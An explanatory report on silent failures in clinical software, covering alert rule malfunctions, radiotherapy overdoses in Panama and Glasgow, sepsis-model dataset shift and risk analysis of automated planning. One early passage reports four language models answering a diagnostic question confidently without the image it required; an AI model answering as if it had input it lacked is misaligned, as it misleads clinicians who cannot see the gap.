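# Silent failures in clinical automation: how they arise, why supervisors miss them and how to monitor for them

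## Clinical automation, the people who supervise it, and silent failure

Clinical automation is software that does part of the work of diagnosing, monitoring or treating patients. A clinician usually supervises it and can accept, change or reject the result. Hospitals use it to warn of dangerous prescriptions, identify patients who are getting worse, mark suspicious areas on scans and plan radiotherapy. A silent failure is a fault that produces a wrong or missing output without an error message or other visible sign.

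*Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy* (Rusanov, Ebert and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case at a hospital in Western Australia that uses software to outline organs and lymph nodes on scans. Staff there rename the outlines to a house standard, which for one group of lymph nodes was CTV48 (CTV stands for clinical target volume, the tissue that the treatment has to reach). Once, the software's default name stayed in place, and the planned dose to those nodes was lower than prescribed. The outline itself may have been good. A plan with a misnamed structure still has all its parts, so only someone who compares the dose at the nodes with the prescription will find the shortfall.

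A crash stops the work, so staff know at once that they need another way to do it. *microbiONT*, a paper on software in which a language model writes commands for identifying microbes from their DNA, calls such failures "loud" and distinguishes them from "silent" ones. If the model uses a setting that does not exist, the failure is loud because the computer rejects the command, and the data are unharmed. If the model misreads the task and writes a valid command for the wrong analysis, the failure is silent because the command still runs, and some microbes may be misidentified.

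Medical questions can produce the same contrast. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), researchers gave five language models a multiple-choice diagnostic question without the image needed to answer it. GPT-4o replied that it could not view the image. The other four picked a diagnosis anyway, and each picked the same one after the researchers shuffled the options. A clinician who saw only one of those four answers would have had no hint that the image was missing. Newer models may well behave differently.

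Engineers who work on dependable computing use "silent failure" more narrowly than this report does, to mean that a system delivers nothing. Medical writers often use it to mean a wrong result that looks right. For example, *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to tumour outlines that are anatomically plausible but incorrect. This report's definition covers both.

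### What the software does and what the supervisor checks

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians alerts, reminders, risk scores or recommendations about a patient. In the simplest kind, the rule-based alert, pharmacists or programmers define a condition, such as an order for penicillin in a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy, and a warning appears whenever an order meets it. The clinician should check whether the warning fits the patient. If no warning appears, there is nothing to check, and the screen looks the same whether the rule is broken or the patient has no allergies.

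A prediction model computes a risk from many measurements, using a formula fitted to past patients. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical models after their introduction, describes one that uses vital signs, laboratory values, orders and nursing documentation to estimate a hospital patient's risk of transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. The ward team reviews a list of patients whose risk is above a threshold. The team can easily see whether a listed patient looks ill, but somebody has to examine patients who are not on the list to find a sick one the model missed.

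Image-reading aids mark or name findings on scans and slides. The review *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (2026) describes two. Viz.ai searches scans for a blocked large artery in the brain and alerts stroke specialists, and Paige points pathologists to suspicious regions and leaves the diagnosis to them. The clinician reading the image should check the marked finding and then the rest of the image, because an aid can miss other abnormalities. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested AI models on difficult real cases and found that the most dangerous image errors were partial reads, in which a system confidently reported one abnormality and went no further. For one pelvic fracture, the answers mentioned the injury but not which walls and columns of the bone it involved, which surgeons need to know to plan the repair. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) also describes wrong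 sides and wrong measurements in reports that otherwise read well.

Language-model assistants draft consultation notes, discharge letters and answers to clinical questions. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* proposes that reviewers of notes verify drugs, doses, allergies, the side of the body, negation ("no chest pain") and follow-up. The proposal is untested, and the same review warns that omissions are harder to detect than visible errors. A reviewer can find an omission only by checking the note against the record or a memory of the consultation. In *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, the protocol for a study of AI-written discharge documents, the treating physician inspects every document and sorts its errors into seven categories, including one for missing instructions and one for statements that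 the source documents don't support.

Automated treatment planning software outlines organs and targets on a scan and works out the radiation beams, so the supervisor now checks outlines instead of drawing them. In *Time efficiency, geometric accuracy, and clinical impact of AI-assisted contouring*, a study of head and neck cancer, contouring by hand took a median of 55 minutes, while reviewing and correcting the software's contours took 17. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) treats review as a separate skill from drawing, for which clinicians need training, and makes whoever approves a contour responsible for its clinical use. Rusanov and colleagues list errors a reviewer may encounter, such as a left eye labelled as the right, missing slices, half a kidney, and a stomach outlined in the rectum. A reviewer who looks will notice the misplaced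 stomach but may miss a prostate outline that stops a few millimetres short.

### How a radiotherapy plan comes about

Planning starts with a CT scan of the patient, and every later step refers to that scan. The next step is to draw the contours, which are outlines of the target and of the organs that the beams should spare. For prostate cancer, these organs include the bladder, the rectum and the heads of the thigh bones. The prescription then sets the total dose and the number of sessions, for example 60 gray (the unit of absorbed dose) in 20 sessions.

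Planners enlarge the target by a margin because organs move and patients don't lie in exactly the same position every day. The enlarged target is called the planning target volume, or PTV. The directive used for the prostate plans in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors in fully automated radiotherapy plans?* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) specifies a margin of 4 mm towards the back and 6 mm in all other directions.

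The next step is to arrange the beams. The treatment machine rotates around a point in the patient called the isocentre, and in the usual technique for prostate cancer it changes the shape of the beam as it turns. Planning software calculates the dose throughout the body and adjusts the beams until the plan meets its goals. One goal in the same directive is that 98% of the prostate PTV receives at least 57 gray, which is 95% of the prescribed dose. Others limit how much of the rectum and bladder may receive a given dose. Finally, a physician approves the contours and the dose, a medical physicist does the physics plan review, and before treatment staff verify that the machine can deliver the plan as calculated.

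A fully automated workflow performs the middle steps of this sequence. The table shows the division of labour in two systems. The university hospital in Heidelberg built one around commercial planning software. The other is a prototype of the Radiation Planning Assistant, a tool designed for clinics in low- and middle-income countries.

| Step | Heidelberg workflow | Radiation Planning Assistant prototype |
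|---|---|---|
| Scan | Staff acquire and import it | A user uploads it |
| Contours | Software | Software, for the targets that a user selects |
| Prescription | A person selects a risk profile and a dose concept | A user enters it; a radiation oncologist approves the form |
| PTV margin | Software, with no manual entry | A user enters it |
| Beams and dose calculation | Software | Software |
| Approval | Physician, then quality assurance | Physician, then physics plan review |

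The few entries that people still make matter a lot, since the software builds everything else on them. Court and colleagues deliberately entered the wrong margin, 3 mm in all directions, for four of their 20 test cases. The resulting plans met their dose goals on the PTV that the software had built from that margin. When the researchers measured the same plans against the PTV that the directive calls for, the median dose reaching 98% of the prostate volume fell from 59.0 to 56.2 gray, below the goal of 57. A plan's dose statistics refer to its own contours, so a mistake in a contour or a margin also shifts the standard people use to judge the dose.

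The same thing happens when a person draws the target wrongly. *Adaptive radiotherapy incident-informed team training* (Forghani, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes a session of adaptive radiotherapy, in which staff redraw the contours and re-plan on the day of treatment. Part of the tumour outline lay outside the area set aside for contouring, and the team noticed only on a scan midway through treatment. When the researchers recreated the incident on a simulator, part of the liver received the full dose meant for the tumour.

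### Full automation in a working clinic

In *Prospective blinded clinical evaluation of a fully automated workflow for prostate radiotherapy*, Neugebauer, Bolten and colleagues (2026) tested the Heidelberg system on 22 consecutive patients. They excluded men with hip replacements or certain earlier prostate procedures, which can change the anatomy. Two plans were made for each patient. For the conventional plan, technologists corrected organ contours drafted by software, a radiation oncologist reviewed them and drew the target, and a technologist optimised the beams. The system produced the automated plan without human input after the start. Radiation oncologists who had not drawn the targets then rated both plans without knowing which was which.

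Preparation took a mean of 87 minutes in the conventional workflow and about 9 minutes in the automated one. The 9 minutes appear to include only the software's running time. They exclude the time spent contouring organs that the software could not outline, which was necessary for eight patients. A clinic would also have to add time for a physician's review.

The raters judged 19 of the 22 automated plans (86%) clinically acceptable, compared with 21 of the 22 conventional plans (95%). They preferred the conventional plan for 11 patients and the automated plan for 4, called the plans equivalent for 6 and rejected both for 1. All three unacceptable automated plans were for patients whose target overlapped a neighbouring organ, and nobody had adapted the planning model for that situation. These percentages are rough because they come from 22 patients at one hospital. Two authors had also received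 travel money from the maker of the planning software. Still, the blinding and the routine setting make this better evidence than most retrospective comparisons.

The automated targets were consistently smaller than the conventional ones, with a median volume of 54.2 cubic centimetres against 68.3. Yet the automated plans scored "good" on target coverage in all 22 patients, compared with 19 for the conventional plans. The raters saw each plan with its own contours, and a smaller target is generally easier to cover, so a good coverage score could hide a target that was drawn too small. Neugebauer and colleagues caution that the smaller targets are not necessarily worse, because the software worked from CT alone, while the physicians also had magnetic resonance images for 10 patients, and physicians differ among themselves about where a prostate ends. They also warn that an undersized target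 may lead to underdosage, so they recommend using the workflow to produce drafts, with a mandatory review in which the physician checks the contours first, and the dose only if the contours are acceptable.

### Words for human error and for measuring it

An omission error is a failure to act because the machine gave no prompt. For example, a nurse does not check on a deteriorating patient because his name is not on the risk list. A commission error is a wrong action taken in response to a wrong prompt, as when a doctor orders a biopsy of healthy tissue because the software outlined a tumour there.

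Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its possible failures warrant. A physicist who approves an automated plan after a glance at the dose summary is complacent even if the plan is sound. Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than the other evidence supports. An oncologist shows this bias by keeping the software's prostate outline when the magnetic resonance image beside it shows the gland extending further. The Royal College of Radiologists also warns of anchoring bias, the pull of whatever interpretation a person sees first. Someone who had drawn the organ before seeing the software's contour might judge that contour differently. Experiments can measure how strong these tendencies are, and a later section covers those on complacency.

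Sensitivity and specificity describe how well a check works, whether a person or a program performs it. Sensitivity is the share of faulty cases that the check flags, and specificity is the share of sound cases that it passes. Suppose that 10 of 100 plans contain a fault, and a reviewer flags 8 of those 10 along with 18 of the 90 sound plans. Sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, but 18 of the 26 flags are false alarms. If faults were rarer and both rates stayed the same, false alarms would make up an even larger share of the flags.

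Both numbers require a label, the true answer or outcome used to judge a model's output. For the deterioration model in *Validation is not enough*, the label is whether the patient went to intensive care within 24 hours, and it typically becomes available 1 to 3 days late. For a sepsis model in the same study, the delay is 3 to 14 days. Contours pose a different problem because the label is usually an expert's drawing, and experts disagree.

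### One fault, many patients

A planner who mistypes a margin harms one patient's plan, but a wrong threshold or misread data field in shared software can affect every patient whose data pass through it for as long as the error remains. The deterioration model just mentioned made about 1.24 million predictions for some 105,000 patients. If a fault in such a model lowered every score slightly, each score would still look ordinary, and the ward team would see only a somewhat shorter list.

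A tendency like the one toward small targets in Heidelberg is hard to see in a single case. Neugebauer and colleagues found it because they had a conventional contour for every patient and could compare volumes across the group. A clinic that used only automated contours would have no second set to compare them with, and its physicians would see one plausible prostate contour at a time.

Court and colleagues propose that each institution store its own default margins so that users have fewer numbers to mistype. This should reduce slips in individual plans, but a wrong default would go into every plan until somebody changed it, and reviewers would see the same margin each time.

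## How clinical software fails without warning

Software that has worked correctly for years can start to fail because something around it changes. Some of the best-documented cases began with routine work that seemed harmless at the time, such as renumbering a drug, installing an upgrade or finding a quicker way to enter data. In another case, nobody had changed the software, but a sepsis alert began to fail because the mix of patients in the hospital changed suddenly.

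### Alerts that stop and alerts that multiply

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, often upsets the thyroid. *Thyroid Monitoring and Amiodarone-Induced Thyroid Disease in Australian General Practice* followed 1,306 patients for 18 months after they started long-term treatment. Of those who had thyroid tests, 18.1% developed an underactive gland and 7.3% an overactive one. But 17.3% of the whole group had no recorded test.

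At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, the electronic record reminded doctors to order a thyroid test for any patient who had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had gone a year without the test. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, traced the reminder's failure to a change in November 2009, when somebody changed the record system's internal code for amiodarone from 40 to 7099 but nobody updated the rule, which still searched for 40. Patients already on the drug kept the old code in their records, so their reminders continued. Patients who started the drug later had the new code, so the rule did not find them.

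For the first year this made no visible difference, because no new patient was due a reminder yet. After that the daily count of reminders fell slowly, as some patients with the old code came off the drug and others started it with the new one. One of the researchers discovered the fault in February 2013, when he was demonstrating the system and happened to choose this reminder as an example. It did not appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. Staff corrected the rule the next day, more than three years after the code had changed.

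Wright and colleagues estimated the number of lost reminders by fitting a trend, adjusted for weekends, to the daily counts from before and after the fault and projecting it across the period of the fault. The trend predicted 33,293 reminders, but the system issued only 23,519, a shortfall of 9,774. The number of patients affected is smaller, since one patient can trigger the same reminder many times and some doctors will have ordered the test without a reminder. The researchers did not measure how many patients missed a test or came to harm.

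The discovery prompted the team to plot the daily counts of all 201 active alerts and look for odd patterns. The table compares the amiodarone case with the three others they investigated.

| Alert | What changed | Estimated effect | Duration | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's internal code | 9,774 alerts missing | Over three years | A chance demonstration |
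| Lead test for two-year-olds | Two stray conditions in the rule | 176,708 alerts missing | 850 days | Researchers plotted the counts |
| All reminders | A software upgrade | 859,182 extra alerts | A few days | Users complained at once |
| Antiplatelet drugs for coronary artery disease | A fault in an outside drug classification service | 69,592 extra alerts | 19 days | Users complained almost at once |

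The lead-test rule stopped working because somebody added two conditions to it, one on the child's gender and one on smoking status, and left both values blank. The system treated a blank condition as false, so the rule could never produce an alert. Wright and colleagues suspect that an engineer meant to edit another rule and opened this one by mistake, in which case any test afterwards would have covered the other rule. The change log, a database that staff updated by hand, had no entry for the lead rule since 2006, and the automatic log was faulty, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened. Somebody had eventually removed the stray conditions, again without recording it. The matching alerts for children aged one, three and four had kept working normally.

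The two faults that produced extra alerts were much easier to notice. In one, programmers had tidied the code that processed reminders and expected no change in what it did. After the upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy showed reminders for mammograms and Pap smears. In the antiplatelet case, a database fault after a server restart made the classification service report that no drug belonged to the antiplatelet class. The alert then appeared for every patient with coronary artery disease, including those already on aspirin. Users reported that fault quickly, but the technical teams took several weeks to find the cause and fix it.

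A doctor doesn't need to know the rules to see that a baby boy should not have a mammogram. A missing thyroid reminder is harder to notice, because the doctor has to remember that the test is due, which is what the reminder is for. A missing reminder can also mean that the patient has already had the test. And each doctor sees only a few patients on amiodarone, so the decline in reminders showed up only in counts for the whole hospital, which nobody was watching.

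Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the physicians who oversee clinical computing at American hospitals. Twenty-seven had seen at least one malfunction of their decision support, and about two thirds saw one or more a year. They named these causes, often several at once:

- an upgrade of the electronic record software (18 respondents)
- changed codes or data fields (18)
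- a rule that somebody had switched on or off by accident (12)
- an upgrade of another clinical system (10)
- database corruption or a fault in another system (7)

Twenty-four respondents had learned of malfunctions from users and 14 from their own use of the system, while only 9 had found any through routine testing and 6 through performance reports. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 had little or no confidence. The sample was small and came from a professional mailing list, so the proportions may not hold for hospitals in general. Probably the more important limitation is that respondents could report only malfunctions that somebody had found. Users were the main source, and they notice extra alerts more readily than missing ones, so the survey probably undercounts silent failures.

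Commercial record systems apparently fail in the same way as the one the Boston hospital wrote for itself. In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018) found similar patterns across organisations and record systems, including outdated codes and trouble at upgrades. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more cases, which involved the codes for how a drug enters the body. Some of these produced false alerts and others suppressed alerts that should have appeared. In 2025, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues were still working out how a large health system could find its faulty alerts (*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*).

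### A plausible dose from an unforeseen entry

A doctor can still order a test when the reminder for it fails, but planning software sets the treatment itself, so a wrong result goes straight to the patient unless somebody stops it.

The Instituto Oncológico Nacional in Panama treated patients with a cobalt machine, in which a radioactive source gives off radiation at a known rate. The dose therefore depends on how long the beam stays on, and planning software calculated that time. Staff placed shielding blocks in the beam to protect healthy tissue, and a physicist traced the outline of each block on a tablet so the software could account for it. When an oncologist wanted a map of the dose as well as a treatment time, the software accepted at most four blocks per beam.

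One oncologist wanted dose maps for beams with five shielding blocks. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001), which Panama's government requested, reports that the physicists at first entered only four blocks and left out the smallest. Patients then received a few per cent less than the prescribed dose, because the software counted scattered radiation from the area that the fifth block shielded. The physicists understood this error and accepted it for the time being.

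In August 2000 the physicists found what looked like a better solution. They traced all the blocks as a single shape, with one loop along the inner edges and another along the outer edges, and the software accepted the entry. The method was also quicker, so they began to use it for beams with four blocks as well.

When both loops ran in the same direction, the software underestimated the dose deep in the body by about half, so it doubled the treatment time. When a physicist traced the second loop in the opposite direction, the treatment time was essentially correct. Nobody had written the method down, so both versions were in use. The manual gave no instructions for tracing blocks, and its section on calculations stated that the direction of an outline made no difference.

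The IAEA team later reproduced the error by tracing a single small block with two loops in the same direction. The block was in the corner of the beam, where it should hardly affect the dose at the centre, but the calculated dose was again far too low. The double loop was therefore enough to cause the error, whatever the number of blocks. The exact fault in the program remained unclear, though consultants from the MD Anderson cancer centre in Texas suspected that it lost track of scattered radiation.

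The computer gave no warning of the error, and its diagram showed every block in its proper place, just as it did after a correct entry. The dose map for a single beam looked different, but pelvic treatments combined several beams, which made the difference less obvious. A second physicist checked every chart, but only to confirm that the first had copied the numbers correctly. Neither recalculated the treatment time by hand, because both assumed that the computer's calculation was correct.

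The long treatment times were a clue. The IAEA team checked ten other pelvic patients from the same period and found that their treatments took about half as long. But the staff treated 70 to 80 patients a day, many of them in the evening with only a technologist present. Patients were followed up at a different hospital, usually by an oncologist other than the one who had prescribed the treatment.

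An outside audit in February 2001 also missed the error, while the faulty method was still in use. The auditors tested the software by measuring the dose in a water tank for beams without blocks and a beam with one block, and the measurements agreed with the prescribed dose to within 2.1%. Nobody told them about the new way of tracing several blocks, and no written procedure described it.

The patients' symptoms eventually revealed the overdoses. In November 2000 oncologists noticed that some patients had unusually prolonged diarrhoea and asked the physicists to review the plans. The physicists checked the charts but found nothing wrong, because they did not check the computer's calculations. More patients developed similar symptoms in December. The physicists began another search in February 2001 and found the error in March, about seven months after introducing the method.

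The IAEA put the number of affected patients at 28. According to *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama*, the institute treated 478 patients for pelvic cancers in those months, and for 56 of them it used the software to calculate treatment times for partly blocked beams. Most patients were therefore unaffected, which probably made the pattern harder to recognise. When the IAEA visited, eight of the 28 had died, at least five of them probably from the radiation. Its team expected about three quarters of the 20 survivors to develop serious complications. A hand calculation of the treatment time, or one measurement in a water tank with the blocks entered the new way, could have revealed the error before the first treatment.

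### An old habit after an upgrade

The training slides in the IAEA's *Prevention of accidental exposure in radiotherapy* describe the practice at the Beatson Oncology Centre in Glasgow before 2005. The planning software calculated the monitor units (the machine's measure of how much radiation to deliver) for a dose of 1 gray. The dangerous step came next, when staff manually multiplied that number by the intended dose per session.

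Staff can safely multiply the software's result by the prescribed dose only if the software calculates for 1 gray. Suppose 1 gray takes 100 units and the patient should receive 1.5 gray per session. Under the old practice, staff multiply 100 by 1.5 and get the correct 150. If the software has already calculated for the full session, it returns 150, and the same multiplication gives 225. This is a 50% overdose, but neither 150 nor 225 looks odd by itself.

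In January 2006 a 15-year-old girl with a brain tumour received 19 radiotherapy overdoses, and her dose was 58% higher than prescribed, according to BBC News' *Radiation report identifies error* (2006). A later UK government review of radiotherapy incidents attributes a calculation error partly to a change in how staff used the planning system after the department upgraded its oncology management software. Reuters' *Paperwork error led to teen's radiation overdose* reports that the immediate mistake was a single wrong entry on the treatment paperwork, which senior staff missed when they checked it. The official investigation, *Unintended Exposure of Patient Lisa Norris During Radiotherapy Treatment* (Johnson, 2006), also identified inexperience and gaps in supervision.

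BBC News reported that the error came to light when the same planner repeated it for another patient and someone caught it. The girl died in October 2006. The inspector who had investigated the case wrote in the Scottish Government's *Unintended overexposure of a patient during radiotherapy treatment* (2016) that she had died of her tumour.

The two accidents call for different remedies. In Panama, the program calculated the wrong time from an entry it should have rejected. A better program would have prevented that, but it would not necessarily have helped in Glasgow, where the danger came from what people did with the program's result. The upgrade there needed a review of every manual step that depended on the old output.

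### A fixed formula and different patients

A prediction model can become unreliable even if its formula stays the same. The formula reflects patterns in past patients' data, such as how often fever accompanies a bacterial infection. If those patterns change, the model still produces a score for every patient. Such a change is called dataset shift, which means that the data a model is used on differ from the data its developers used to build it.

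The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from Epic Systems, a maker of electronic records software, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In spring 2020, patients with COVID-19 began to arrive, many with fevers caused by the virus. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that this fundamentally changed the link between fever and bacterial sepsis and led to false alerts. The hospital's committee for clinical AI switched the model off in April, three to four weeks after the first COVID-19 admission and after nurses complained about too many alerts.

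*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted sepsis alerts in Michigan and three other health systems. It compared the week three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case with the week three weeks after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%, and reached 23% two weeks later.

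These figures support the nurses' complaints, but they don't show that the model had become less accurate, which Wong and colleagues did not test. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and even a perfectly accurate model would have flagged a larger share of them. The chair of the committee that switched the model off co-wrote the earlier letter and was in a good position to judge. Still, the published counts don't distinguish false alerts from those caused by a real increase in very sick patients.

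Nurses noticed the surge within weeks, but the same model had a less visible problem that predated the pandemic. University of Michigan researchers examined almost 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases, according to DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*. Nurses could complain about the alerts they saw, but it took a large retrospective study to count the sepsis patients for whom no alert had appeared.

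A hospital can also change a model's input by replacing its software, even if the kind of patient it admits stays the same. In the *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, Finlayson and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs. Its accuracy dropped suddenly when the data management software changed from CareVue to MetaVision. The new software recorded even identical measurements slightly differently, and the model worked across both products only after researchers had adjusted its input. The cause resembles the amiodarone fault, but that reminder rule produced nothing for patients whose code it did not recognise, whereas a model with garbled input can still return a number for everyone.

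The supplement gives several other examples of ordinary administrative changes that can disturb a model. When American insurers moved to a new edition of the diagnosis codes, the recorded frequency of one in six diagnostic categories shifted at once by more than 20%. New billing codes for sepsis raised the number of recorded severe cases 2.8-fold almost overnight, far faster than the disease itself could plausibly have increased. A model trained on such records may learn billing habits along with the illness.

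Models can also depend on details clinicians would consider irrelevant. In one analysis, the timing of a laboratory order mattered more to the prediction than the result for up to 86% of the tests. If a ward starts ordering such a test routinely, its patients' risk scores could therefore rise without anyone becoming sicker. In another analysis, ink marks from a surgical pen changed the specificity of a melanoma detector by up to 40%.

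### Who was in a position to notice

People missed these failures partly because the output looked normal. The Panama charts contained a treatment time for every beam and a correct diagram of the blocks, so a check for missing or miscopied entries found nothing. At Brigham and Women's, a screen without a thyroid reminder also looked normal.

The people who saw the output also tended to have little to do with the change. Analysts who maintain drug codes often work separately from those who write alert rules, and at Brigham and Women's the rule's authors did not act on the new code. In Panama, the physicists had devised the new tracing method, but the auditors did not know about it, and nobody had asked the manufacturer about it. The clinicians in Michigan, by contrast, could hardly overlook the pandemic, and they had reason to question an alert that depended partly on fever.

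Responsibility was often unclear. The manufacturer of the Panama software had put a general disclaimer in its manual that made users responsible for verifying every result. The users relied on the software, and the hospital did not require anyone to test a new method before treating patients with it. In Boston, Wright and colleagues were surprised to find that clinicians often knew about malfunctioning alerts while safety leaders and software developers mostly did not. Michigan did better because its nurses' complaints reached a committee with the authority to switch the model off.

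Both investigations recommend checks when something changes. Wright and colleagues want hospitals to tell everyone who maintains alerts about new codes, retest existing rules after each change, and have someone other than the author do the testing. The IAEA wants a formal test of every new planning procedure and a manual check of the calculated treatment time. These checks depend on somebody knowing about the change. They offer less protection when the patient population changes gradually, because no one person makes that change and there is no obvious day to run the test.

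## New kinds of error in automated radiotherapy planning

The hospitals in Boston, Panama and Glasgow learned how their systems could fail only after the failures had happened. Teams that build or introduce automated planning try to predict failures, usually with a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Staff go through the process step by step, list the ways each step can go wrong (the failure modes) and score each one. The published lists describe in detail how automation changes planning errors, although most entries are forecasts.

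*Curbing the Errors From Automated Tools Based On An FMEA* (Nealon, Balter and colleagues, 2021) lists 290 failure modes for the Radiation Planning Assistant. Of these, 126 are specific to the automated workflow, and the other 164 also occur when people plan by hand. Even these shared errors can become harder to catch with automation, because fewer people handle the plan between the first entry and the final approval.

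### Wrong instructions to the software

Automation removes many copying errors because the software passes the prescription from one step to the next, but it also passes on a wrong prescription. In *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*, Kisling, Johnson and colleagues (2019) analysed the Radiation Planning Assistant for cervical cancer and were especially concerned about a physician who means to change the default prescription and forgets. The plan then has the usual dose for that kind of patient, so a reviewer has little reason to question it. The same mistake happens in manual planning, where other groups have also rated a wrong prescription as potentially severe. But a person building the plan by hand has a chance to question the prescription while working.

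The prototype that Court and colleagues tested for prostate cancer accepts only numbers within a permitted range. This stops absurd entries, so the wrong entries that get through look reasonable. In two of the test cases the researchers entered 66 gray instead of 60, and the software made a plan for 66. *Failure modes and effects analysis for clinical implementation of online adaptive radiotherapy* (Balaji, Wegener and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 risk analyses of adaptive treatment and describes a "domino effect", in which one early error, such as a contour that extends outside the body, makes all the later steps invalid.

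Choosing the wrong protocol is a larger version of the same mistake. A protocol, or template, can set the targets, dose and beam arrangement, so one wrong selection can produce a complete and consistent plan for a different kind of treatment. Manual planners use templates too. Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026), in *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, listed wrong templates, such as one with the wrong beam energy, among the possible failures in a generic treatment workflow. Wegener, Käthner and colleagues (2024), in *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis*, compared a risk forecast for an adaptive radiotherapy system in Würzburg with the first year of its use. Using a wrong or outdated template ranked below 20th in the forecast but fifth after that year, in which staff saw more problems with templates and planning than they had expected.

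Sometimes the protocol is right for the disease but the patient is unsuitable for automated planning. The Radiation Planning Assistant's order form includes questions about suitability, and Kisling and colleagues considered two ways a wrong answer could cause harm. An artificial hip can disturb the software's contours of the pelvic bones, which determine the shape of the beams. Earlier radiotherapy does not affect the new plan, but the patient's tissues have already received some dose. The second case is harder to notice because the plan itself has no errors. People who plan by hand can also overlook earlier treatment, but if they know about it they can change the technique, whereas an automated workflow produces its standard plan for any patient staff assign to it.

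### Errors in the software's work and in transfer

In the cervical cancer technique that Kisling and colleagues studied, four beams enter the body from the front, back and both sides. The software shapes each beam's opening around landmarks on the pelvic bones. Badly shaped openings received the highest possible score for frequency. Human planners also draw bad openings, so a physician has to review them whether a person or the software draws them. The same group had earlier found that non-specialists could not reliably recognise a bad opening, even with correct examples beside it.

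Contouring software has similar trouble with patients who differ from those in its training data. *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy* attributes such failures to image quality, artefacts, and unusual tumours or patients. Staff in Würzburg delivered 400 adaptive sessions in one year and reported 24 occasions on which the proposed target outline was inadequate and simply moving the original outline would have worked better. Planners may also misjudge unusual anatomy, but two of them will often make different errors.

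Errors can also occur when plans move between systems. The Radiation Planning Assistant produces a document for the physician to review and files that the clinic imports into its planning system. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) describe a user importing an older draft instead of the approved plan. Two groups of users in South Africa, asked about the findings, said that exporting the wrong plan was a practical concern. In Würzburg, almost half of the problems in the first year involved non-adaptive treatments on the new machine, mainly because staff had to import those plans by hand. Clinics that plan manually also move files between systems, and Rangel and colleagues list a beam going missing in transfer, but a separate automated planning product adds at least one more transfer.

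### Approval without a real review

Even if a physician approves a manual plan without looking at it properly, in many clinics that physician drew the target and a planner has worked through the case. In a fully automated workflow, the final reviewer may be the first person to look at the contours or the dose.

Nair and colleagues describe three ways this review can fail to happen: a user assumes the software has already made all the necessary checks, staff each assume somebody else is responsible, or the clinic has never assigned anyone to check the contours. The South African users replied that in their clinics physicists check the plans and radiation oncologists do a final review, but they agreed that people could become complacent if they believed the software had "already checked everything".

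Some automation reduces the opportunities for error. *Safety and efficiency of a fully automatic workflow for auto segmentation* describes a contouring workflow that requires no mouse clicks. Its developers judged that this reduced the risk from eight failure modes, seven of them serious for patients. A sensible comparison should therefore count both the errors that automation removes and those it adds.

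### How a risk priority number works

The AAPM's *TG100 Implementation Guide*, from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, recommends building a table with a row for each failure mode and columns for its causes and effects. The team then gives each failure mode, or each of its causes, three scores from 1 to 10. Occurrence (O) is how often it is likely to happen, severity (S) is how much harm it could do, and detectability (D) is how likely it is to go undetected. A high D score therefore means that the error is hard to detect. The product of the three is the risk priority number:

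RPN = O × S × D

It ranges from 1 to 1,000, and teams deal with the highest numbers first.

Kisling and colleagues gave their highest score to a misplaced isocentre. Before the scan, staff put three small markers on the patient's skin, and the software finds the isocentre from their positions. Other objects that look bright on the scan, such as wires on the skin, can make it misplace the isocentre. The team scored this cause 7 for occurrence, 9 for severity and 8 for detectability, so its RPN was 7 × 9 × 8 = 504.

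The developers then added a second algorithm that looks for the markers in a different way, and the system flags the plan for human review if the two results disagree. They also added an instruction to the plan document for the reviewer to check the isocentre. With these checks, the team lowered the detectability score from 8 to 5, which gave 7 × 9 × 5 = 315. Occurrence and severity stayed the same, because a check does not make the error rarer or less harmful. The table shows how the checks changed the scores of this and four other failures.

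| Failure and cause | O | S | D before and after | RPN before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isocentre misplaced because of other markers | 7 | 9 | 8, 5 | 504, 315 |
| Main beam opening badly placed by the algorithm | 10 | 7 | 6, 4 | 420, 280 |
| No comprehensive review by the physician | 3 | 10 | 10, 10 | 300, 300 |
| Isocentre misplaced by the algorithm | 4 | 9 | 8, 4 | 288, 144 |
| Prescription wrongly left at its default | 4 | 9 | 7, 7 | 252, 252 |

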